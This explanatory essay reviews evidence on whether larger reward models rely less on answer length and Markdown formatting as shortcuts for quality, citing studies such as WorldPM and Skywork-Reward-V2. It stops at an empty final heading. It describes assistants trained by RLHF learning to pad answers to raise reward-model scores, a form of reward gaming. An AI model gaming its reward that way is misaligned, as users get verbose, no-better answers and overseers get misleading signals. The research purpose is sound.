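# Whether larger reward models rely less on length and stylistic shortcuts

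## What reward models learn and how their shortcuts are measured

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give each answer a single score that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers mainly use reward models to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, the reward model scores the assistant's answers and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to score higher. The assistant therefore also learns the reward model's mistakes.

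Some of those mistakes are systematic. Many reward models give higher scores to longer answers, and to answers with more lists, headers and bold text, even when the extra material adds nothing. Such a feature is called a shortcut when it correlated with quality in the training data and the reward model uses it in place of quality. Length bias is a change in score caused by length alone, at equal quality. It can go in either direction, since some recent reward models give longer answers lower scores.

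Developers can scale up a reward model by starting from a bigger base model (the pretrained language model that becomes the reward model, whose size is measured in parameters) or by training on more human comparisons. One might expect either to reduce the model's reliance on length. Whether it does depends on why reward models rely on length and on what counts as evidence of that reliance.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

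The training data consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks may come from paid annotators, votes on a public forum or another language model. Developers usually replace the base model's last layer with one that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. That number, r(x, y), is the reward for answer y to prompt x.

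A preference pair contains no target value for r, only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap by turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner:

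loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, and the pairs on which the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one have the most influence.

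The formula has no term for quality, so any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss. If longer answers win more often than not, putting some positive weight on length will lower it. The loss also depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt changes no predicted probability. Comparisons therefore fix a reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). An answer that scores 4 on one prompt need not be worse than an answer that scores 6 on another, which matters when researchers look for a trend in scores across many prompts.

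Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. In RLHF, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the assistant to write answers with a higher average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant's parameters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also lists automated red-teaming (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave) and filtering training data. A bias in the reward model carries over into all of these uses.

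### Early evidence that scores rise with length

Concern about length bias is almost as old as RLHF for language models. The results below date from 2020 to 2023 and describe earlier reward models. The best-known results come from models built on 7-billion-parameter base models and trained on 100,000 preference pairs or fewer, whereas later developers have used millions.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), models trained on human comparisons wrote longer summaries than the human reference summaries because labelers preferred longer ones within the task's limit of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from which model wrote it and the logarithm of the length ratio. They then set that logarithm to zero, which corresponds to summaries of equal length.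 The model trained on human feedback still beat the supervised baseline at every length.

A year later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tried to remove the length preference from the labels instead. Labellers had to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and pick the one that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their choices. So the preference for length in human labels depends at least partly on what labellers think they are judging.

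By 2023 researchers had turned their attention to the reward models themselves. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted reward against length for 4,000 answers, scored by a model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Scores rose steeply with length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) conducted the most thorough early study, *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with forum votes as labels) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic labels). They then ran PPO against each reward model and asked how much of the improvement came from length.

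| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model after PPO on a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

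The top two rows show the main finding, that the labels favor longer answers only slightly, while the reward models trained on those labels favor them much more. In the well-known result in the bottom row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, and got nearly the same win rates.

That last result calls for caution because the judges were language models standing in for human annotators, and they may also favor long answers. On WebGPT, the length-only run's answers averaged 118 tokens, against 230 for the run with the learned reward, so length cannot explain all of its wins. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model contributed by forcing the assistant to lengthen its answers with sensible content instead of repetition.

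They also tried to fix the reward models by balancing the data, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT the correlation with length vanished, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that the reward model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so label imbalance evidently doesn't fully explain it.

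According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the earliest reward models were biased towards length and formatting, and these biases have persisted in later generations.

### Two reasons to reward length

A reward model that learns to match its labels can still rely on length more than the labels do. Reward models can favor longer responses for two separate reasons, and scale affects each differently.

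A reward model can use length as a proxy for quality that it cannot assess directly. Longer answers are often better because they cover more or show their reasoning. A model that cannot check a proof can still detect that one answer has worked steps and the other is a single line, and favoring the one with worked steps will be correct more often than not.

The labels themselves can also favour length. Annotators in a hurry may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, or may simply like more text. Shen and colleagues identify annotators' inclination towards longer text as one way in which length becomes confounded with preference. A reward model that reproduces this inclination is accurate in the narrow sense that it predicts the labels correctly.

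An invented example, with numbers taken from no study, shows how the two combine. Suppose people judge an answer by q + 0.2s, where q is its quality and s its length. The 0.2 is the preference for length in the labels. Suppose also that each extra unit of length goes with 0.5 more quality on average, with scatter of variance 1 around that line. The reward model measures length exactly but measures quality with an error of variance v, which is smaller for models that judge quality better.

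The best guess at quality then mixes two sources. Length alone suggests 0.5s. The noisy reading gets a weight of 1/(1 + v) and the length-based guess gets the rest, v/(1 + v), which is the standard rule for combining a noisy measurement with a prior guess of variance 1. Adding the labels' taste gives the best total weight on length:

weight on length = 0.2 + 0.5 × v/(1 + v)

| Error variance v | Weight on the quality reading | Weight on length | Correlation of score with length |
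|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (poor judgement) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 (good judgement) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0 (perfect judgement) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

(The last column assumes that length itself has variance 1.)

As the model gets better at judging answers, the part of the length weight that stands in for quality falls from 0.4 to 0.1 to zero, while the 0.2 that reflects the labelers' taste for length stays the same. If a larger base model judges answers better, its reliance on length should fall, but only to the level that the labels support. Reducing it further takes different labels or some correction after training, because more pairs of the same kind would carry the same taste.

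The example also explains how a model can correlate with length more strongly than its labels do. The labels correlate with length at 0.57 and the model with poor judgement at 0.84, even though that model uses its two inputs to predict the labels as well as possible. So weak judgement alone could produce the amplification that Singhal and colleagues saw, without any fault in training.

Real training may add further problems. Singhal and colleagues sorted training pairs by how confidently the reward model ranked them. The confident predictions, including most of the confident mistakes, closely followed the rule that the longer answer wins. They suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer happens to win, has an outsized influence on what the model learns.

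A weight of 0.6 on length is harmless as long as longer answers are better. But if an assistant learns to write longer answers that are no better, the reward model adds 0.6 for each unit of padding, where the labelers would have added 0.2.

### Correlation, phi and style control

Researchers use four measures of reward models' reliance on shortcuts. Disagreements about the effect of model size often arise because studies report different measures. Three of the measures use existing answers, while the fourth, from RM-Bench, uses answers constructed for the test.

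The oldest measure is the plain correlation, from −1 to 1, between an answer's score and its length. A pooled correlation combines answers to many prompts, as in Shen and colleagues' plot of 4,000 answers. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt and then averages over prompts, as Singhal and colleagues did with eight answers per prompt.

Pooled and within-prompt correlations between length and score can differ a lot. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts with five reward models, and the average absolute correlation was 0.316 pooled and about 0.10 within prompts. Part of the reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss never compares scores across prompts, so some prompts can have high scores for all their answers. If those prompts also call for long answers, the pooled correlation rises. When Fein and colleagues applied a published length correction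 that works on all prompts together, the pooled figure fell to 0.037 but the within-prompt figure rose slightly to 0.116. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N, which always chooses among answers to one prompt.

The phi coefficient does a similar job for pairs. It is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here "the model prefers this answer" and "this answer is longer". Count the pairs in each of the four combinations, writing n₁₁ for yes-yes, n₀₀ for no-no, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ for the mixed cases. Then

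φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁·n₀·n·₁n·₀)

where the terms under the root are the row and column totals. Take 100 pairs in random order, with the first answer the longer one in half of them, and a model that prefers the longer answer 70% of the time. The counts are 35, 35, 15 and 15, and φ is 0.4. In balanced data like this φ is just twice the share minus one, so the label shares of 55.7% to 63.1% in Singhal and colleagues' datasets correspond to a φ of about 0.11 to 0.26.

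One can also compute φ for the human labels on the same pairs and compare the two. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WorldPM*, a study of reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the models' predictions tracked length and Markdown (the markup behind lists, headers and bold text) more closely than the human labels did. The size of this gap is more informative than the models' φ alone, because some of the correlation may be justified.

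Style control adds style features to a regression, which estimates their effects separately from those of the other variables. The 2020 summarisation study did this with length ratios. Later work borrows the version in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The Arena normally fits a Bradley-Terry regression to the votes, giving each model one strength score. LMSYS added four terms, for differences in token length and in the number of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference enters as a proportion, (A − B)/(A + B), so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a big gap and 500 against 520 as almost none.

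Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long, so the list coefficient included part of the effect of length. The length coefficient can be inflated in the same way if the regression omits some other feature. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation for a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality.

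In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues tested a reward model this way by replacing the strength numbers with the model's own scores. They predicted human labels from a·D + b·Z, where D is the difference between the two scores and Z is the list of style differences, and chose a and b to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. A positive b means that people give length or formatting more weight than the scores do, and a negative b means that the scores give it too much. The researchers then compared the loss with and without the style terms. A reward model that gives length less weight than the voters do predicts the labels poorly without the style terms and better with them.

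### Style-varied pairs and RM-Bench

Correlations and regressions use existing answers, in which length and quality are confounded. The alternative is to write answers for the test, changing the style while keeping the substance the same. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of this kind.

They introduce the problem with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers its score only to 4.47. Adding an uninformative seven-word clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is to the end of the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the padded wrong answer a 54% chance of being preferred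 to the correct one.

RM-Bench has 1,327 such test items covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model cannot score well by recognising a stronger model's style. For chat, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and used unit tests and known solutions to pick one right and one wrong. Each safety item pairs an answer with a refusal, and the refusal is better only when the request is harmful rather than merely alarming in its wording. The harmful answers come from an uncensored model.

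Liu and colleagues then varied the style of the answers. GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown, so they used the originals as the "detailed with Markdown" version. They had GPT-4o strip out the formatting to make a plain-text "detailed" version, then summarise that into a "concise" one. In the chat domain, the right answers average 40 tokens when concise, 351 when detailed and 423 with Markdown. The differences are much smaller in code, where the averages are 503, 628 and 664.

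With three versions of the better answer and three of the worse, each item gives nine comparisons:

| Better answer ↓ / worse answer → | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the better answer has the richer style. Normal accuracy averages the three cells in which both answers have the same style, and Hard accuracy averages the three in which the worse answer has the richer style. Random guessing gets 50% on each.

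A reward model that relied only on substance would score the same on all three. One that relied only on length and formatting would score close to 100% on Easy and close to 0% on Hard, yet still average 50% overall. The style gap is therefore a better measure of reliance on style than the overall average. It is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, in percentage points. A gap of zero means that style made no difference, and a negative gap means that the model favoured plain answers. When RM-Bench appeared, even the top-ranked model had a large gap and scored below 50% on Hard.

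Of the four measures, this one comes closest to the definition of length bias because it changes the style while keeping the substance the same. In the invented example, it captures the whole weight on length, whether 0.6, 0.3 or 0.2, regardless of the cause. It does not separate the part that better judgement would remove from the part that comes from the labels.

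## The case that larger reward models depend less on style

Larger base models usually judge answers better, so they should rely less on length as a stand-in for quality. This is the main reason to expect scale to help. A fair test changes only the model's size or the number of preference pairs. Comparisons between published reward models rarely do this, because a model with 70 billion parameters from one company and a model with 8 billion from another also differ in training data, base model and much else. Two studies from 2025 come much closer, and both found that reward models depended less on style at larger scale.

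### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

The study with the larger models is *WorldPM*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Wang and colleagues wanted far more preference pairs than annotators could label, so they used votes from public forums. For each question they sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted the answer) and labeled the one with more net votes as preferred. They first trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The StackExchange model did best on every outside benchmark they tried, so they used only StackExchange for the main runs, about 15 million pairs.

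They then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on these pairs, using the same learning rate and batch size for each. Every model saw each pair only once, so a checkpoint saved after one million pairs is in effect a model trained on one million pairs. The runs therefore show the effects of both more data and model size.

Wang and colleagues measured reliance on style by computing φ for length and for the number of Markdown markers on held-out StackExchange pairs. Both figures tended to fall as the models got larger and were trained on more data, while accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. φ was higher for length than for Markdown markers, both for the models and for the human labels.

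The labels' φ is also positive, since StackExchange voters somewhat favour longer answers. Wang and colleagues think this is natural because longer replies usually take more effort to write. But the models' φ stayed above the labels' φ, so the amplification that Singhal and colleagues had seen in much smaller training runs shrank with scale but did not disappear. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model with too little training or capacity relies on features that are easy to detect.

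The fall in φ and the rise in accuracy partly reflect the same change. A model that predicted every label correctly would have the same φ as the labels, so if a model starts with a higher φ than the labels, its φ must eventually fall as it gets more accurate. Looking at which pairs the models got better at is more informative.

### Which pairs the models learned first

Wang and colleagues split the held-out pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer was chosen. Very early in training, the model was already right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, and this figure stayed about the same after that. On pairs in which the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about the same number of points, so going from 7.5 million pairs to 15 million helps about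 as much as going from 75,000 to 150,000.

The Bradley-Terry loss would produce this order. A preference for longer answers fits most of the data, so the model learns it quickly. The pairs it still ranks badly, which influence training most, are then mostly those in which the shorter answer won. To reduce the loss further, the model has to find features that explain both these pairs and the ones in which the longer answer won.

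Converting these accuracies into a φ requires one more number, the share of pairs in which the longer answer won. If that share is 60%, close to the 59.6% in the Stack dataset that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer wins 60 of every 100 pairs. The model prefers it in 82% of those, or 49.2 pairs. The shorter answer wins the other 40, and the model wrongly prefers the longer one in 43% of them, or 17.2 pairs. The model therefore prefers the longer answer in 66.4 of every 100 pairs. If the longer answer comes first in half of the pairs, φ is twice that share minus one, or 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the labels.

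Only the first row of the table below uses measured accuracies. The other rows show what happens if accuracy on the longer-answer pairs stays at 82% and accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs keeps rising.

| Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Overall accuracy | Pairs in which the model prefers the longer answer | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 0.33 |
| 65% | 75.2% | 63.2% | 0.26 |
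| 73% | 78.4% | 60.0% | 0.20 |
| 82% | 82.0% | 56.4% | 0.13 |

When accuracy on the pairs where the shorter answer won is 73%, the model's φ equals the labels' φ, yet the model is still 9 points less accurate on those pairs than on the others. A model that was equally accurate on both kinds of pair would have a φ of only 0.13, because its errors in both directions would dilute the correlation. So a φ equal to the labels' does not mean that the model ignores length. In *WorldPM*, the models' φ stayed above the labels' φ, so their accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs must have stayed below about 73%, if the other two numbers are right.

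The early φ shows amplification under both assumptions, but the amount depends heavily on the assumed share of pairs won by the longer answer. With a 55% share, the early φ is 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the labels. With a 65% share, it is 0.37, compared with 0.30.

### What style control adds

The φ analysis covers only held-out StackExchange pairs. People wrote these answers, mostly to technical questions, and they look little like a chat assistant's output. To judge whether the trend carries over, we need Wang and colleagues' tests on other data, some of which seem at first to have gone badly.

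On test sets of polished but wrong or irrelevant answers, loss fell steadily with more training data at all three model sizes. More data did not lower the loss on three sets of subjective judgements, which contained votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and labels from GPT-4. On these sets, the 72B model did no better than the 7B model.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward models' scores were coming to depend less on length than the preferences of the people and the AI judge did. They tested this by adding style terms to control for style. These terms lowered the loss on the Arena votes and the GPT-4 labels, and they helped more as model size and training data increased. They made little difference on HelpSteer2, where annotators had followed strict guidelines. With style controlled, the 72B model was better than the 7B model overall,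 though still slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels. More data still didn't help on these sets, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

The widening gap on the Arena and GPT-4 sets could also mean that larger reward models have started to prefer short answers, rather than becoming neutral about length. Either change would make them disagree with voters who like long answers, which would make the style terms more useful.

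The appendix on style control gives some further support. Length alone accounted for more of the effect than Markdown alone, and controlling for both worked best. With more training, the benefit of style control stayed constant or shrank on tests with right answers and on tests with deliberately flawed answers, whereas it grew on the subjective sets. HelpSteer2 rates answers for verbosity, and the models' loss on those ratings rose during training, meaning their scores became a worse guide to which answer was wordier.

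The clearest numbers for size come from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 72B base models on three ordinary preference datasets and tested them with and without style control. One test used the chat part of *RM-Bench*, with only its original answers. Both the right and wrong answers are long and have Markdown, but the wrong ones average 489 tokens against 423 for the right ones, so a reward model that favours length will tend to choose wrongly. The table gives accuracy for models with no prior training on the StackExchange pairs.

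| Fine-tuning data | 7B, scores alone | 7B, style controlled | 72B, scores alone | 72B, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 51.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 57.4% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 57.0% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

With HelpSteer2, the 7B model is barely better than chance until the regression corrects for style, which adds 26 points and brings it within 3 points of the 72B model. The same correction adds 3.5 points at 72B. The smaller model could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well, but it also rewarded length, and that outweighed everything else it rewarded.

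The same pattern holds on two other tests built from flawed answers, OffsetBias and the hard chat questions in the RewardBench benchmark. Style control helps the 72B model less than the 7B model in all nine comparisons across the three tests and three datasets. The difference is sometimes small. On the hard chat questions after HelpSteer2 training, style control added 18.8 points at 7B and 15.5 at 72B, so a 72B model can still be quite sensitive to style.

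Training on the 15 million forum pairs before fine-tuning also usually reduced the benefit of style control. On *RM-Bench*'s chat questions, the benefit fell from 23–26 points to 14–17 at 7B but did not change consistently at 72B. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, it shrank at both sizes on all three datasets. After HelpSteer2 training, for example, it fell from 18.8 points to 9.1 at 7B and from 15.5 to 7.0 at 72B. The forum pairs also made the 72B model more accurate, and on questions with right answers, Wang and colleagues found larger gains at 72B than at 7B.

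These figures are less reliable than they look. The chat part of *RM-Bench* has only 129 items, and the regression is scored on the same pairs used to fit its style weights, which makes the controlled figures look better than they are. Still, both model sizes were evaluated the same way, and a 20-point difference on HelpSteer2 is too large for either problem to explain.

### Seven reward models on the same 26 million pairs

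The second study measured style bias more directly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from a pool of 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used human annotators and language models to select 26 million of them. They trained seven reward models on those pairs, four starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models and three from Meta's Llama 3 series. All seven used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and the same batch size and context length. They trained an eighth model on additional pairs.

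The team then ran all the models on the full *RM-Bench* test, including its style variants.

| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
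| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrinks with each increase in model size in both families. It falls by 13.7 points on Qwen3 over a thirteenfold increase in parameters, and by 23 points on Llama over an eightfold increase. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from higher Hard accuracy. When the wrong answer has the richer style, the smallest Qwen3 model picks it 45% of the time and the largest 30%. Easy accuracy starts above 90% and has little room to rise, so part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect.

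The decline is uneven. Qwen3's gap falls by 2.2 points from 0.6B to 1.7B, 9.1 points from 1.7B to 4B, and 2.4 points from 4B to 8B. With four sizes, it is hard to tell whether the larger middle drop reflects a real threshold or noise, and extrapolating linearly would be unwise.

The two 8B models were trained on the same pairs and have roughly the same number of parameters, yet one has a gap of 21.8 points and the other 10.5. That difference is nearly as large as the improvement from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. So parameter count is only a rough proxy for whatever reduces the gap.

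Normal accuracy is a better candidate, since it comes close to measuring judgement when styles are equal. Across the seven models, higher Normal accuracy goes with a smaller style gap, regardless of family. The only exception to this order is Llama 3B and Qwen3 4B, which are in the middle and within a point of each other on both measures. Llama 8B has by far the highest Normal accuracy, 95.0 against 85.7 for Qwen3 8B, and by far the smallest gap. We would expect this pattern if models use length as a proxy for quality they cannot assess, and it implies that a small model with good judgement would also have a smaller style gap.

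The pattern covers only seven models, and both measures come from the same test items, so it can't prove that better judgement caused the smaller gap. Something about the Llama 3.1 8B base model could have produced both. That model also comes from a different release than the two smaller Llama models, so the last step up in that family changes more than size.

Another team has closely reproduced at least one of the Hard figures. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) retested the 1.7B Qwen3 model in *BiasReducer*, while developing a method for editing biases out of reward models, and got a Hard accuracy of 59.96%, compared with the Skywork team's 59.7%.

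The main limit is that the clean measurements of the style gap only go up to 8B. The Skywork team trained nothing larger because of the cost of training and the difficulty of deploying larger models, although they expected larger base models to do better. Wang and colleagues went up to 72B in *WorldPM*, but they left out *RM-Bench*'s style variants because they had their own way of controlling for style. The evidence from larger models therefore comes from φ and from regressions.

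### Pairs of models from the same family

Other developers have released reward models in two sizes. These give weaker evidence because two sizes aren't enough to show a trend, and outsiders can't always confirm that only size changed.

In the original *RM-Bench* results, Liu and colleagues tested two InternLM2 reward models, with 7B and 20B parameters. The 7B model had 85.4% accuracy on Easy and 45.1% on Hard, while the 20B model had 82.6% and 50.7%, so the style gap fell from 40.3 points to 31.9. Normal accuracy hardly changed (70.7% and 71.6%), and neither did the overall average (67.1% and 68.3%). The larger model relied less on style without being noticeably better at judging substance. This fits the trend with size, but not the explanation that larger models rely less on style because they judge substance better.

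J1 is a pair of judges, based on Llama models with 8B and 70B parameters, that write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison, Liu and colleagues list an *RM-Bench* average of 73.4% for the smaller judge and 82.7% for the larger. This is a big improvement, but we can't tell from an average whether the larger judge has better judgement or relies less on style. Easy and Hard accuracy could each have risen by 9 points, leaving the gap between them unchanged. As the InternLM2 pair shows, the gap can also change a lot while the average stays about the same.

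The GRM series gives weaker support. The *BiasReducer* tests by Liu and colleagues include a 3B and an 8B GRM model, both built on Llama. Hard accuracy was 48.9% for the 3B model and 50.9% for the 8B model. The tests also include a set of Chatbot Arena votes chosen so that style conflicts with the preferred answer, and on these the 8B model did slightly worse, at 34.1% against 36.2%.

A larger reward model can have a larger style gap when the models come from different families. In Skywork's previous generation of reward models, an 8B model based on Llama had a style gap of 21.2 points, while a 27B model based on Google's Gemma had a gap of 46.8 points. Size could still help within a family, but that would be less useful to developers, who often choose between base models from different families.

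Comparisons across papers are riskier still, because the same model can get very different scores. The InternLM2 7B model has a Hard accuracy of 45.1% in the original *RM-Bench* results and 58.25% in *BiasReducer*, and the 20B model has 50.7% in the original results and 62.8% in the Skywork team's table. These gaps of 12 to 13 points are more than twice the difference between the two sizes in the original table. Different averaging methods probably explain part of the gap. The original benchmark gives its four domains equal weight, while *BiasReducer* counts every pair equally, and a third of the items are safety questions, on which most reward models do well. A trend in size is only convincing when one team has tested all the models in the same way.

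### More recent size sweeps

In a third study with a single recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5 base models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters and compared how well each worked in RLHF. They found that style swayed the larger reward models less. After style control, models trained with the smaller ones had larger drops in their scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers. The finding supports the *WorldPM* result at the same upper size and with different training data. The study also measured the effect of using the reward models for training, which φ on a fixed set of pairs does not measure.

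Researchers ran at least two more size sweeps in 2026, but neither measured style. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters to choose the better of two short stories, then used each judge's choices to train a story-writing model. Bigger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. In their fit, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) for judges that answered directly and 116 for judges that reasoned first.

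They did not compare story length across judge sizes, but they found that 94% of the best stories written under one 4B judge began with the same line. That judge still rated these stories well, as did the larger model that served as the reference for quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of pairs as well as the size. They trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on up to 300,000 comparisons and measured how much better the selected answers got. The gain grew roughly as

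√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the assistant may drift from its starting point. When K is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25%. This is the same kind of slow return that *WorldPM* found on pairs in which the shorter answer won. More data keeps helping, but each further step takes many times as much of it.

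Neither of these studies provides much evidence about style, because in both, the larger reward model that supplied the training labels also judged the results. That model had 32B parameters in the story-writing study and 70B in the other. If it scores long answers too highly, a smaller model that learns the same bias gets credit for accuracy. Such a size sweep can show that larger reward models agree better with an even larger one, but showing that they had stopped rewarding length would require human judgements or pairs that vary in style.

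## The case that preference data matters more than size

Larger reward models usually depend less on style when the training recipe is the same, but size is a poor predictor of this dependence across recipes. Some of the largest reward models do badly on *RM-Bench* when the wrong answer has the richer style, and a model with under 1% of their parameters does about as well as they do after training on carefully checked preference pairs. One explanation is that the preference labels, and how carefully they are checked, mostly determine how much a model relies on style.

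### Style gaps of the largest reward models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared their models with earlier ones from other developers. The table lists three of the largest earlier models, the team's previous 27B model, and two of the new ones. Nvidia made both Nemotron models, and INF made INF-ORM.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
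| Nemotron-340B | 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 44.4 |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Gemma v0.2 | 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 base | 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 base | 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

The 0.6B model has a Hard accuracy of 54.8%, level with INF-ORM, ahead of the other 70B model and just behind Nemotron-340B. Its accuracy is still 35.5 points lower on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Nemotron-340B has a smaller gap of 24.9 points because it also makes many mistakes on the Easy pairs. Style affects the 0.6B model about as much as a 70B model, which is surprising given the difference in size.

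Nemotron-340B scores qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, which ought to keep length out of the correctness score. Liu and colleagues checked this when they introduced *RM-Bench*, by plotting the two scores for concise and detailed answers. Correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so even 340 billion parameters and a separate verbosity score did not make the model's correctness scores reliable.

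The models in the table differ in almost everything, including base model and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of data. The original *RM-Bench* results include a better-controlled comparison between two 70B models from the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2.5 series. The one trained only on UltraFeedback scored 78.3% on Easy and 45.4% on Hard, a gap of 32.9 points. The one trained on a mixture of datasets scored 72.8% and 50.7%, a gap of 22.1 points. Normal accuracy, which measures how well the models judge answers of equal style, was almost the same (64.8% and 65.6%). In this one pair, changing the data at a fixed size moved the style gap by about 11 points.

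Small differences in these figures mean little, because InternLM2 and OffsetBias, an 8B model, both have different scores in the original results and the Skywork table. OffsetBias's Hard accuracy is 50.2% in the first and 56.9% in the second. Nemotron-340B's figures match exactly, perhaps because the Skywork team copied them. The Skywork paper is also inconsistent about INF-ORM's drop from Normal to Hard accuracy, which is 36 points in the text and 26 in the table. So 54.8% against 56.1% is a tie, but the 8B model that scores 86.5% is too far ahead for these discrepancies to matter.

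### How the Skywork team curated its pairs

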